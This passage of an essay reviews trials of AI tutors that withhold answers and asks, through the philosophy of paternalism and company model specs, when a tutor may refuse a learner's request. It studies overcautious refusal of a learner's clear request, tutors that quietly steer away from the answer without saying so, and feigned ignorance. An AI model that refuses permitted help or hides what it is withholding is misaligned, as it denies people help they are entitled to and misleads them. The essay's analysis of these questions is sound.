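One participant in the last group left out a whole side of the yard because of the gate and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be with no gate, then how the gate changed it. When the participant left out the side again, the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just ten feet of it, and the participant corrected the equation. If a participant still had no correct equation after six replies, the tutor gave and explained it.

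Participants reached the correct equation with the tutor's help after 131 of 206 errors (64%). They then took a test without the tutor. On harder versions of the practice problems, they averaged 54%, compared with 48% for people who had read the general explanation and 42% for those who had also read about their own mistake. Asher and colleagues found that the tutored group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups combined. That would put the average tutored participant at about the 59th percentile of the people who read explanations.

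The researchers had predicted no benefit, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result. But the statistical evidence is weak. The p-value was .048, just under the usual limit of .05, and the tutored group had no significant advantage on a question like the river fence problem or on one that combined several ideas.

The tutored group also took longer, spending 13.3 minutes on the three problems while the other groups spent about 7. In terms of the assistance formula, both learning and the time it took went up. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent another six minutes on more problems. Asher and colleagues expect students with many gaps in their knowledge to learn more from guided correction even when time is equal, but they haven't tested this. The tutored participants didn't seem to mind the extra time, and found the session more interesting and less frustrating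 than participants who read explanations did.

People who saw only the correct equation averaged 41% on the harder versions of the practice problems, and neither kind of explanation reliably beat that. A tutor could explain the student's own mistake instead of withholding the answer, and language models write such explanations well, but here they had no detectable advantage over the bare answer. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research usually finds explanations more helpful than the correct answer alone, and they suggest that beginners may not have known enough to use these ones. One short session of problems about fences is too little evidence to give up on explanations.

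All four groups had to try each problem before getting any help, so the first attempt can't explain why the tutored group did better. Withholding the answer might explain it, but the tutored group also got to try again, worked on smaller questions, received feedback on each reply and had an encouraging partner. Software could provide a second try without a language model.

### The same idea in ordinary classrooms

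Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a related design with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, the students spent one mathematics period on NUMI, a practice platform with short videos and exercises. Half had an AI tutor. When a student without the tutor made a mistake, NUMI showed the worked solution. The tutor guided students through the solution step by step after their first mistake. After later mistakes, it alternated between guiding them and letting them review the solution.

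Students with the tutor could also sometimes click for help before starting a problem. The tutor then offered two first steps, and they had to choose between the correct one and one based on a plausible misconception.

The researchers also chose half of the students at random and required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This was meant to give students a reason to understand the help they got with one question, since they would have to solve the next one alone.

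About a week later, the students took a four-question test without the tutor. Among those who had practised under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2% of students who had the tutor during practice correctly answered the question on their first exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who didn't. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, so the tutor probably hadn't just made students better at taking tests. The evidence for a gain is suggestive at best (p = 0.065). Without the rule, the tutor made almost no difference to learning. The rule alone didn't improve learning either, although it raised the share of students who got three in a row by nearly 29 percentage points.

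The tutor's additional gain of three percentage points is small, but the whole lesson lasted only one class period, and practising the first exercise at all raised test scores by only about 4.3 points. The comparison was also demanding, because students without the tutor got a full worked solution straight after a failed attempt, which is a good way for many beginners to learn.

NUMI also partly answers the question about time that the fence experiment left open. Every student had the same class period, and those with the tutor completed fewer questions but did at least as well as the others a week later. However, they spent longer on the first exercise and had less time for the second, so the extra time may explain some of their gain on the first.

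The lesson records show that students spent those minutes recovering from mistakes. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer. These figures are weaker evidence than the test results, because they cover only students who made mistakes, and the tutor affected who made them.

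### Making students wait for the tutor

Some teachers would rather delay access to the AI than change what it tells students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested delayed access with 334 university students at a laboratory in Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an excerpt from an economics textbook before a multiple-choice test, and were paid for correct answers. One group had only the text, another could use an AI tutor throughout, and a third had to read for ten minutes before using it.

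The researchers expected the wait to help, but it seems to have made the tutor less helpful. Students with the tutor from the start scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, too little to distinguish from chance. The paper's summary says that unrestricted access significantly outperformed restricted access, but the difference of 0.21 had a p-value of 0.066, which makes it about as uncertain as the gain from NUMI's tutor.

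How students used the tutor makes the result easier to believe. Even those with full access read for nearly six minutes before asking anything, and they asked more as the session went on. Those who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor appeared, then fewer. Fischer and colleagues think these students had built up questions during the enforced reading, when an early answer would have helped them follow the rest of the text. When asked how long someone should read before using the tutor, students suggested 15 to 17 minutes on average, which is longer than the wait that appeared to hurt.

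This result is evidence against a fixed waiting period, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a tutor should give hints or answers. The tutor answered questions freely in both groups, and the students were reading a text, not doing exercises whose solutions they could copy. The group that waited also had only 15 minutes with the tutor, while the other group had 25, so some of its disadvantage may come from getting less help rather than from getting it later.

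### Trials that can't separate withholding from the rest

Several other trials of AI tutors have encouraging results that people could easily take as support for withholding. The largest is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), which covered 7,200 students and randomly assigned classes to use AI immediately or a term later. Students took exams without AI, and the researchers compared their scores with those from earlier years. AI raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of whole classes.

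Most of the instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their reasoning before seeing answers. But instructors designed their own tools, which also included role-play, extra practice questions and help finding course materials. The average class used AI for three different teaching purposes. Li and colleagues say the trial is too small to tell which designs worked better. Not every instructor could get their tool to hold back. One reported, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details".

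In a trial on the British platform Eedi, 165 students aged 13 to 15 chatted with a human tutor, chatted with Google's tutoring model LearnLM, or read prewritten hints, according to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*. On the next, harder topic, students succeeded 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the hints. Human tutors checked LearnLM's replies before students saw them, and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. The trial therefore supports a supervised AI tutor over fixed hints. It can't show that withholding answers helped students, because no group had a tutor that gave answers freely.

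The same notes describe Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies for human tutors to give students. In a trial with 1,000 elementary-school students, those whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. These tutors asked students to explain their thinking more often and, according to Oreopoulos and colleagues, gave away fewer answers. Because the two changes happened together, it's hard to say how much either contributed to the gain.

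*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating withholding answers from requiring an attempt. The researchers randomly assigned 153 students in a university course on mathematical proof to get two AI tools either early or late. One was a chatbot instructed to avoid final answers and complete proof steps. The other commented on a student's proof only after the student submitted it. Students with early access scored 2.56 points higher on homework, but no differently on the next exam.

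Once everyone had access, every 100 additional messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower. Use of the feedback tool showed no such pattern. Chen and colleagues recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because students chose which tool to use and how much to use it. Struggling students may have sent more messages and would have scored lower anyway. The researchers adjusted for earlier scores and confidence, but unmeasured differences may remain.

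Their logs also show that a chatbot told to withhold answers can easily fail to do so. In one conversation, a student replied to a guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", and the chatbot gave the next step. When the student asked outright for the answer, it gave the step after that. A trial of a tutor that does this measures only the effect of making students ask again before they get help.

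### Why the trials disagree

The table sorts the trials that bear most directly on hints and answers by what the other students got.

| Students without the guarded tutor had | Trial | Difference in test scores for the guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that answers | Bastani and colleagues | Avoided the chatbot's 17% loss |
| A chatbot that answers | Li, Liu and Ye | 13.4 points higher |
| A chatbot that answers | Bassner and colleagues | Not significant |
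| A chatbot that answers | Blasco and Charisi | Not significant |
| No AI | Bastani and colleagues | About the same |
| No AI | Bassner and colleagues | Not significant |
| A search engine | Li, Liu and Ye | 9.2 points higher |
| An explanation after each attempt | Asher and colleagues | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| A worked solution after each mistake | Oreopoulos and colleagues | 3 percentage points higher with the three-in-a-row rule, p = 0.065 |

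The biggest gain is over a chatbot that gives answers, which is a weak comparison if students use it to skip the work. Gains over a worked solution or an explanation are smaller but more informative, because a sensible designer would consider those as alternatives. Comparisons with ordinary teaching are harder still to interpret. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) reports a trial in which college students learned either from an AI tutor or in an active-learning class. The two differ in so many ways that a designer can't use the result to decide whether a tutor should give answers.

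Differences in comparison groups don't fully explain the mixed results, since four trials compared guarded tutors with chatbots that give answers and only two found a difference. What students do before they get help may also matter. Asher and colleagues argue that any tutor that lets students seek help before making an attempt should undermine learning. In their own experiment, students had to make an attempt before they could get help. An ordinary chatbot lets students paste in a problem before they have read it properly, and even a guarded one will then give hints before they have tried to solve it.

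Tutors also differ in who starts the conversation. The tutor in the fence experiment began a chat after every submission, and NUMI's tutor stepped in after mistakes. Many others respond only when the student opens a chat box beside the exercise, as Khanmigo did in a two-year school trial that found small gains. A student who gets a problem wrong and never opens the box receives neither an answer nor a hint, however well the tutor would have handled the request.

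Testing early could also hide a benefit, as it did in the memory experiment on rereading. Asher and colleagues and Fischer and colleagues tested people right after they studied, so either team might have got a different result a week later. Results from delayed tests are mixed. Li, Liu and Ye still found a benefit weeks later, but NUMI's gain after one week was small and uncertain.

### What no trial has isolated

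Withholding the answer and requiring an attempt are easy to confuse because many tutors do both, but a tutor can do either without the other. A tutor requires an attempt when it gives no help until the student has submitted something. NUMI without AI let students try a problem and then showed them everything, including the answer. A Socratic chatbot can start asking questions before the student has tried the problem, and never give the answer.

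None of these trials tested withholding the answer separately from requiring an attempt. Bastani and colleagues compared a chatbot that gives answers with one that gives hints, but neither required an attempt before giving help. Asher and colleagues required an attempt from everyone and then changed several things at once. When a tutor that withholds answers does well, the cause may be the withholding, the first attempt, the second attempt or the smaller questions in between.

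An experiment with four groups could separate the first two. Half of the students would have to submit an attempt before getting help. Within each half, some could get the full solution on request and others only hints. All of them would use the same model, with the same tone and for the same number of minutes, and take a test a week later. Another experiment could vary when the tutor gives the answer. The fence tutor gave it after six replies, and nobody knows whether two would have been enough.

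The missing evidence matters quite a bit for Ines, who has already tried her equation and got x = 4. The tutor can show her the solution now if most of the benefit comes from the first attempt, but it should keep her on this equation a little longer if the benefit comes from correcting the mistake herself. At the pace of the fence experiment, that would add about two minutes a problem, or twelve minutes over the six problems she has left.

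## Whether a tutor may override what a learner asks for

Ines has asked for the answer, and those twelve minutes are hers to use as she chooses. Even if research proved that she would learn more by correcting her own mistake, a tutor that replied with another hint would be putting its own judgment, or its operator's, in place of hers. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means limiting or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. A standard example is a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings. The tutor's case is less clear, because it hasn't stopped Ines from doing anything. She can still ask a friend or paste the equation into another chatbot.

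### Is holding back paternalism at all?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by leaving it undone, if:

- this interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- the other person hasn't consented to it;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will make the other person better off, or promote their interests or values.

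The condition about reasons rules out exams, where a tutor withholds answers to protect the grade. A tutor that withholds "x = 6" so that Ines will learn is acting for her good (or the people who set it up are, if a program can't have beliefs about anyone's good). A company may also have mixed reasons, such as building a tutor that withholds answers partly because schools won't buy one that doesn't. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict for such cases.

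Ines hasn't consented, since she asked for the opposite. People also haven't consented to being managed if they don't know it is happening, as when a tutor steers every reply away from the answer without saying so and the student never notices.

Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. His clear cases include lying, imposing requirements, and withholding information that someone has a right to. He is less sure about a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear what liberty the father has taken away.

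A tutor that declines to supply an answer looks much like that father. Nobody owes Ines the solution to her homework, but what the operator promised makes a difference. She has some claim to a solution if her parents pay for an app that advertises instant solutions, but very little if her school told the class that the tutor gives only hints. We have to settle what she is entitled to before we can say whether the tutor has interfered, and Dworkin accepts that this means the concept is no longer purely descriptive.

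*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition, which counts any interference with someone's decision-making, even by omission, that goes against their will or preferences. Withholding the answer from Ines probably counts, since she had decided how to spend the rest of her evening. But Suber (1999), in *Paternalism*, describes the paternalist's means as coercive, and a refusal that Ines can get round in ten seconds is hardly coercive.

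It seems fair to call withholding an answer a mild form of paternalism, which becomes less mild as the learner has fewer other places to turn. If her school laptop blocks every other chatbot, for example, she is stuck with the tutor's hint. Being paternalistic doesn't make withholding wrong, since parents and teachers are routinely paternalistic and most people are glad of it later.

### Mill, Feinberg and the request at eleven o'clock

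The classic objection to overriding people's choices for their own good is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) starts from Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to protect others, never merely for that person's own benefit. Dworkin finds two arguments for this principle in Mill, one based on consequences and one based on the absolute value of free choice. In Dworkin's view, the first supports only a presumption against interference, and even the second leaves room for some paternalism. Mill, for example, wouldn't let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

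If Ines were forty, Mill's principle would count heavily against refusing her. The tutor could warn her that she'll probably repeat the mistake, and then it should answer. But she is about fourteen, and Mill limited his principle to people "of ripe years". For children he reversed the burden of proof, so whoever objects to the paternalism has to give the reason. Mill's exception means that some adult may decide for Ines, but it doesn't follow that a software company may, let alone a language model on its own initiative.

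Joel Feinberg's soft paternalism applies the same rule at any age. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines it as the view that interference is justifiable only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the passer-by has to let him cross.

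With Ines, the tutor could do that by saying, "You added the 2 and the 3, and you could make the same mistake on the next problem. Do you want the answer anyway, or would you like to spend thirty seconds on that mistake?" If she still wants the answer, the tutor gives it to her.

Learners often lack the relevant facts. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students in active-learning classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. They mistook effort for failure and smooth lectures for good teaching. This finding gives a soft paternalist a good reason to inform Ines, but it is no longer a reason to refuse her once she knows about it.

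A learner who asks for the answer at eleven at night with six problems left should still count as choosing voluntarily. If tiredness and a deadline made a choice involuntary, hardly any decision about homework would be voluntary, and soft paternalism would permit almost everything that hard paternalism does.

A hard paternalist thinks that others may sometimes overrule even a voluntary and informed choice. On this view, the tutor could keep giving hints after Ines had heard the warning and repeated her request. But the familiar examples involve suicide and motorcycle helmets, where the person may not get a second chance. Ines can learn tomorrow what she skipped tonight, and the gains found in the trials are too uncertain to count for much against a clear request. A hard paternalist would have a stronger case for overruling her if she habitually copied every answer.

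Philosophers also distinguish interfering with someone's means from interfering with their ends. Suppose Ines wants to pass Friday's test. Copying "x = 6" is a poor way to do that, so a weak paternalist would let the tutor withhold the answer for the sake of her own goal. If she doesn't care about algebra at all, only a strong paternalist, who is willing to call her goals mistaken, could defend withholding it. Most students are harder to classify because their goals conflict. Ines wants to pass the test and to be asleep by midnight, and neither goal is more truly hers.

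### Defaults with a way out

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein would leave Ines free to choose, and would change only what happens if she does nothing. They call this a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people towards what they themselves would consider better, while leaving every option open and the incentives roughly unchanged. A tutor that offers a hint first, with a "show answer" button beside it, fits that description. It may not be paternalistic at all by Dworkin's conditions, since it does not interfere with anyone's liberty.

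But the button has to be easy to find and work on the first click. If the tutor responds to each click with "One more try first?" or hides the button three menus down, it makes the answer harder to get, and Thaler and Sunstein's defence no longer applies. Some older tutoring systems fail this test because they made students wait for the last hint or took off points for it.

Dworkin worries that nudges often work because people stay with whatever they are given, so someone who saves for retirement out of inertia hasn't become any better at making decisions. This matters more for a tutor than for a pension plan, because school is also supposed to teach students to judge when they need help. A student who takes the hint only because it appears first may learn some algebra, but she won't learn to make that judgment.

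### A child's knowledge and a child's future

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, defines it as interfering with how someone pursues a question, without consulting them, to improve their knowledge or understanding. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury because jurors tend to give it too much weight.

Ahlstrom-Vij sets two tests for such a practice. First, the evidence must make it highly likely that everyone affected will be better off in what they know than under the alternatives. Second, the practice must not conflict with other relevant reasons, such as fairness or welfare. A blanket rule against giving answers fails the first test, because learners who have never seen a method often learn more from a worked solution. A tutor that withholds answers only when a particular learner is likely to benefit does better,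 and Ines is a good candidate because she has made one identifiable mistake. But under the second test, the tutor must also consider her need for sleep.

The comparison with juries is also imperfect, because "x = 6" is true and won't mislead Ines the way a criminal record can mislead a jury. If the answer harms her, it does so by letting her skip the work.

The argument that suits schools best comes from Feinberg's *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), which argues that adults hold some of children's rights in trust until the children are old enough to use them. A six-year-old can't choose a career, but adults can wrong her now by closing careers off. The idea helps explain why schooling can be compulsory, and it stops applying at adulthood, when the trust expires. It applies fairly easily to Ines, because someone who never learns to handle 3x will find it hard to become an engineer.

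Still, the argument is a better reason to teach algebra than to refuse any one request. Copying a line of homework at eleven o'clock does not limit Ines's future. Autonomous adults also have to decide when to push on and when to get help, and learning this takes practice, which includes making some bad decisions. Favero and colleagues, writing about software that records everything students type, want AI in education to protect students' right to make mistakes without fear of judgment. But that right would be weak if it covered wrong sums and not poor decisions about how to do them.

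### A promise made on Sunday

Suppose that on Sunday Ines herself switched on a study mode, a setting in which a chatbot guides the user towards an answer. On Wednesday night she wants the tutor to just give her the answer. If her decision on Sunday still counts as consent, the tutor isn't being paternalistic by withholding it, because it is doing what she asked.

Philosophers often compare holding someone to an earlier request with the story of Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks, and to ignore him if he begged to be untied. Most people who switch on a study mode have agreed to much less. They have asked for hints but haven't said what should happen if they change their minds.

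There are reasons to follow the decision Ines made on Sunday. She was rested, she was thinking about the whole term, and she was preparing for exactly this moment. But on Wednesday she knows more. The sheet is longer than usual, the hints may not have helped, and she is the one who will be tired in the morning. An earlier decision shouldn't automatically override a later one based on better information.

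A sensible tutor would consider what has changed since the learner asked for hints only. If the only change is that she now feels the temptation she foresaw, the tutor can remind her: "On Sunday you asked me to stick to hints. Shall I still do that?" If she says no, her consent has ended, even in the middle of a problem. Volunteers in medical research can leave a study halfway through, and it would be odd to give a learner less freedom.

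A learner could also ask the tutor for a firmer rule, such as making her wait ten minutes for any answer, however much she complains. Holding her to that seems acceptable because she chose the length of the wait and can close the app whenever she likes.

Under the rules for current models, the same decision to get only hints can, oddly, be easier or harder to reverse depending on where the software stores it. OpenAI (2025) tells its models that a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. If Ines types "only hints, please" at the start of a conversation, she can cancel that later by typing "just tell me the answer." But if she switches on a hints-only mode whose instructions outrank her own messages, the same request won't work, and she has to leave the mode to get the answer.

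Learners could easily leave the study modes that the large AI companies released in 2025. OpenAI introduced one in July that users could turn on and off during a conversation. Anthropic's learning mode began in April as a feature for universities and later became a style that any user could pick from a menu. Google's Guided Learning, released in August, was also an option that users selected in the Gemini chatbot. In all three, the chatbot answers by default and learners have to ask it to hold back, which is the reverse of Thaler and Sunstein's arrangement.

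### Who gives the tutor its instructions

OpenAI's ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command, determines the outcome of Ines's case. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then the developer who builds the product, then the user. Guidelines that the model can drop when the context calls for it come last.

OpenAI kept its example of a ninth-grade algebra tutor in the 2025 version of the Model Spec. The student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and covers 40 square metres. When the student demands the solution, the tutor in OpenAI's approved reply suggests working it out together and asks how to turn the garden into an equation. OpenAI counts a reply that starts on the solution as a violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially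 unchanged after the October 2026 revision, so a developer's instruction to withhold the answer should still take precedence over the student's request.

OpenAI gives developers this much freedom because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will do worse in an open market. That is a fair argument about adults, who can delete an app. Ines didn't choose her school's tutor and can't switch to another, so the market protects her only if the school notices that the tutor refuses too often. The operator's authority over her must therefore have another basis, most naturally the school's responsibility for her education. A company that sells a homework app directly to teenagers has a much weaker claim to that authority.

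Without an operator's instruction, a model that follows OpenAI's rules has little room to withhold an answer the learner asks for. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users can override. For example, someone who asks the model to roast them will generally get a roast, despite a default against abuse. A learner who says "just tell me the answer" would presumably override a default in favour of teaching.

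OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the October 2026 revision, which makes human agency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), that means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For Ines these aims conflict, because withholding the answer may improve her understanding but goes against her choice.

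In a passage of the revision that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI leans more toward user choice, warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out what a user could later regret, such as sending an angry email, but a guess about what the user would choose after more thought doesn't count as the user's choice. Under this approach, which is roughly soft paternalism, a tutor may ask Ines whether she'd like to see where 5x went wrong, but it should give her the answer if she says no.

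Mowshowitz complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. The old tutoring example has the same weakness. It includes an explicit instruction from the developer, so it doesn't help a model that has to tutor an impatient fourteen-year-old without one. Ines's age might matter in itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. That premise could support withholding more from Ines than from her mother, though OpenAI presents the principles mainly as guidance on safe, age-appropriate behaviour.

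Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should act and why, says that relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for them, but the case changes if the person has said that they want to improve. This gives the model a little more freedom to act on people's considered wishes than OpenAI's warning does, and more chances to get those wishes wrong. The approach works best when the learner has stated an aim, but Ines has said only that she wants the answer.

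Under the Department for Education's standards for AI in schools and colleges in England, products should not give final answers or full solutions by default. The standards have a public authority that a private app lacks, and the phrase "by default" seems to let a teacher decide otherwise. They don't apply to an adult using a chatbot at home.

Company documents like these describe what a model should do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that measure how well they follow it.

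### The same demand from four people

Learners differ so much in age, authority and purpose that the same message, such as "just tell me the answer", can deserve opposite replies.

Withholding the answer is easiest to justify for a nine-year-old doing fractions in class. Mill's exception for children applies, the school has taken responsibility for what she learns, and there is a teacher in the room. Whether she consents matters little, since she can't judge how useful fractions will be to her at twenty. But a bad refusal hurts her more than it would an adult. She can't switch to another product, and when the hints are bad she may conclude that she is stupid. The tutor may therefore withhold the answer only if the teacher can see that she is stuck and step in.

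A tutor may withhold answers to a university student's graded homework because her grade means something to employers and other students only if the work is hers, and because she accepted the rules of the course when she enrolled. These reasons would hold even if withholding taught her nothing, so they avoid Mill's objection to making an adult learn for her own good. They apply only to graded work. If the same tutor refuses to show her the solution to an optional practice problem, it is acting for her own good, so it should warn her once and then show her the solution.

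A retired man who is learning Italian for pleasure is not accountable to anyone else for his progress, so only his own goal of learning the language can justify withholding a translation. The tutor may remind him of that goal once, but if he says that dinner is ready and he just wants the sentence, the tutor should give it to him.

The last person is a gardener who needs to know how many metres of fencing to buy. She isn't trying to learn anything, so to refuse her the tutor would have to act on the strong paternalist's view that people ought to want to understand quadratic equations. Anthropic's test also supports giving her the answer, since she would presumably endorse relying on the tutor however long she thought about it. But her message may look exactly like the university student's.

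Ines falls between the nine-year-old and the university student. Her school may tell its tutor to withhold answers, but she is old enough to have reasons that should change the tutor's decision.

### Honesty while holding back

People who disagree about when a tutor may withhold an answer can still agree on much of how it should do so. For example, it should never pretend not to know the answer. Human teachers often do this ("Hmm, I wonder what x could be"), and it does no harm when the class knows they are pretending, but Ines may not know that the tutor is. Dworkin says a speaker lies when they assert something they don't believe and intend the listener to believe it. He thinks even a kind lie needs strong reasons to outweigh the wrong, while Kantians rule out lying altogether.

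Feigned ignorance should also worry someone who cares only about consequences, because a student who thinks her tutor can't solve 2 + 3x = 20 has no reason to believe it when it tells her that 5x is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Spec in August 2026, and feigned ignorance would be hard to reconcile with that heading. But a plain question such as "What would you subtract first?" asserts nothing, so it can't be a lie.

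The tutor should also say that it is holding something back. Dworkin considers the idea that a hidden influence limits people's autonomy if they would reject it once they knew about it, and a student who wants the answer quite likely would. The reply that OpenAI approves of in the garden example doesn't tell the student that the model is withholding the solution. When the student demands a step-by-step solution, the model answers "Let's solve it step by step together", which repeats the student's words but offers something else. Users may not know that the developer's instruction exists, so this student could easily think the model is slow or obtuse. One more sentence would fix that: "Your teacher has set me up to give hints, so I won't write out the solution."

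Openness may not weaken the effect, even though designers may fear that it will. Dworkin cites some evidence from a 2014 study of end-of-life care by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which a default option remained just as influential when the researchers told people why they had chosen it. Decisions about dying differ greatly from algebra homework, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish that the same is true of tutoring.

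When a tutor explains why it is withholding an answer, the learner can challenge the reason. If the tutor tells a learner that she seems ready to find this step herself, she can reply that she missed the lesson, and the tutor can correct its estimate of what she can do. The tutor has to give its real reason. Saying "I want you to learn this" is misleading if the tutor is holding back because the homework counts towards her grade.

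She also needs to know how to get the answer, whether by trying once more, clicking a button or asking her teacher in the morning. Then she can plan her evening, and the refusal is far from the coercion that Suber describes. For graded work, the tutor may only be able to tell her when the solutions come out. Anthropic's constitution sets a minimum of this kind that applies whatever the operator's instructions. By default, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. That minimum is slightly too low for a tutor, because a student who reads "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the tutor is refusing or doesn't know how to help.

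### The tutor doesn't know Ines

An old objection to paternalism is that outsiders are bad at deciding for other people. Suber observes that paternalists assume they can decide more wisely than the people they act for, and a tutor has less information than most. It has an equation, a wrong answer and a five-word message, none of which shows whether Ines has been looking after her little brother since four o'clock or whether the worksheet counts towards her grade.

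The tutor should tell the learner that she added the 2 and the 3, a mistake she hasn't noticed, and let her weigh it against everything else. It doesn't need to know her whole life to do this, because she knows what her evening is like. It can also ask about her aims, though what learners say they want only loosely matches what they do.

Designers still have to set a rule for people they will never meet. Suppose, for illustration, that withholding the answer is right for seven learners in ten, and that a wrong refusal does as much harm as a right one does good. If learners can't override a refusal, the other three get the wrong treatment. If the tutor makes overriding easy and those three do it, some of the seven will too. The option does more good than harm as long as fewer than three of the seven use it. This argument holds even for someone who places no value on autonomy. It is weakest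 for the nine-year-old, who might override every refusal, so her requests to override should go through her teacher, who knows her.

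## Judging what lies behind a request for the answer

A tutor that has taught Ines for a few weeks has more to go on than a five-word message. Before it replies to "just tell me the answer", it can look at:

- her attempt so far, since 5x = 20 points to a particular mistake and an empty box points to nothing;
- her past results on equations like this one;
- how long she has spent on the problem;
- which hints she has already had, and how long she kept each one open;
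- the wording, since "is it 6?" suggests that she has done some work and "just tell me" doesn't;
- what the task is for, such as practice, a grade or revision before a test.

Any of these signs can mislead. A student who hasn't typed for ten minutes could be thinking hard or taking a phone call. A teacher has to tell the tutor whether the worksheet is graded.

### Asking in order to learn, and asking in order to finish

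Psychologists distinguish instrumental from executive help-seeking. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, describe instrumental help-seeking as asking for hints or explanations while still working to understand the material. Executive help-seeking means getting a finished solution and skipping the effort that would have taught the student something. "How do I get rid of the 2?" is instrumental, and "just tell me the answer" sounds executive.

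But the wording is only a clue, because the difference depends on how the learner uses the help. Some of the geometry students who clicked through to the last hint seem to have studied it as a worked example. Another student could politely ask for one explanation after another until they added up to the whole solution, and learn nothing.

### Clicking through hints, and never asking

Help abuse means relying on help for steps the learner could manage alone, and help avoidance means not asking when help would be useful. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, cites an analysis in which 30% of students' actions were requests for one hint after another, made too fast for them to have read the hints. Ryan Baker, who studies the logs of educational software, uses the broader term "gaming the system" for getting right answers by exploiting how the software works, which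 includes clicking through hints and entering guesses until the tutor accepts one.

Students sometimes avoid help for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Roll and colleagues list beliefs that seem to lie behind students' behaviour, such as that only weak people ask for help, or that making an error is better than asking for a hint. Software can also give students a good reason not to ask. Almeda, Baker and Corbett point out in *Help Avoidance* that in Cognitive Tutors, asking for a hint before trying a step usually lowers the student's skill bar, which teachers and classmates can see.

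Almeda and colleagues studied when avoiding help is linked to poorer learning, using records from 72 undergraduates in one module of a genetics tutor and 52 in another. They counted a student as avoiding help when the tutor's estimate of the student's knowledge was low and the student got a step wrong without first asking for a hint. Students who did this more often generally scored lower on later tests of what they remembered and could apply to new situations. The link was strongest for the first attempt at a step and had mostly disappeared by the third.

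Almeda and colleagues conclude that students who need help should ask for it on the first attempt, which is in tension with tutors that require an attempt before giving any help. But the measure counts only steps that students got wrong. Weaker students get more steps wrong, so some of the link would appear even if hints were useless. Almeda and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a study in which students who tried a step before asking for help were more likely to work things out for themselves.

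### The Help Tutor

If poor help-seeking is associated with poor learning, teaching students to seek help well should improve their learning. The Help Tutor, an attempt to teach this skill, ran alongside a geometry tutor. It compared each student's actions with a model of good help-seeking and showed a message when a student rushed through hints or guessed when they should have asked for help. Students still decided what to do next.

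Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011), in *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, report two classroom studies, with 58 and 67 students. In the first, the Help Tutor flagged 17% of students' actions as errors, and students with more of these errors improved less in geometry (a correlation of −0.42). The second study added a lesson on seeking help and exercises in which students judged their own knowledge.

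Students eventually made fewer help-seeking errors and asked for the bottom-out hint less often. In the month after the second study, with the Help Tutor switched off, students who had used it spent 12 seconds reading a hint before asking for the next, compared with 8 seconds for students who had never used it.

Their geometry did not improve in either study. The test scores were nearly equal, so they show no trend to suggest that a larger study would have found a gain.

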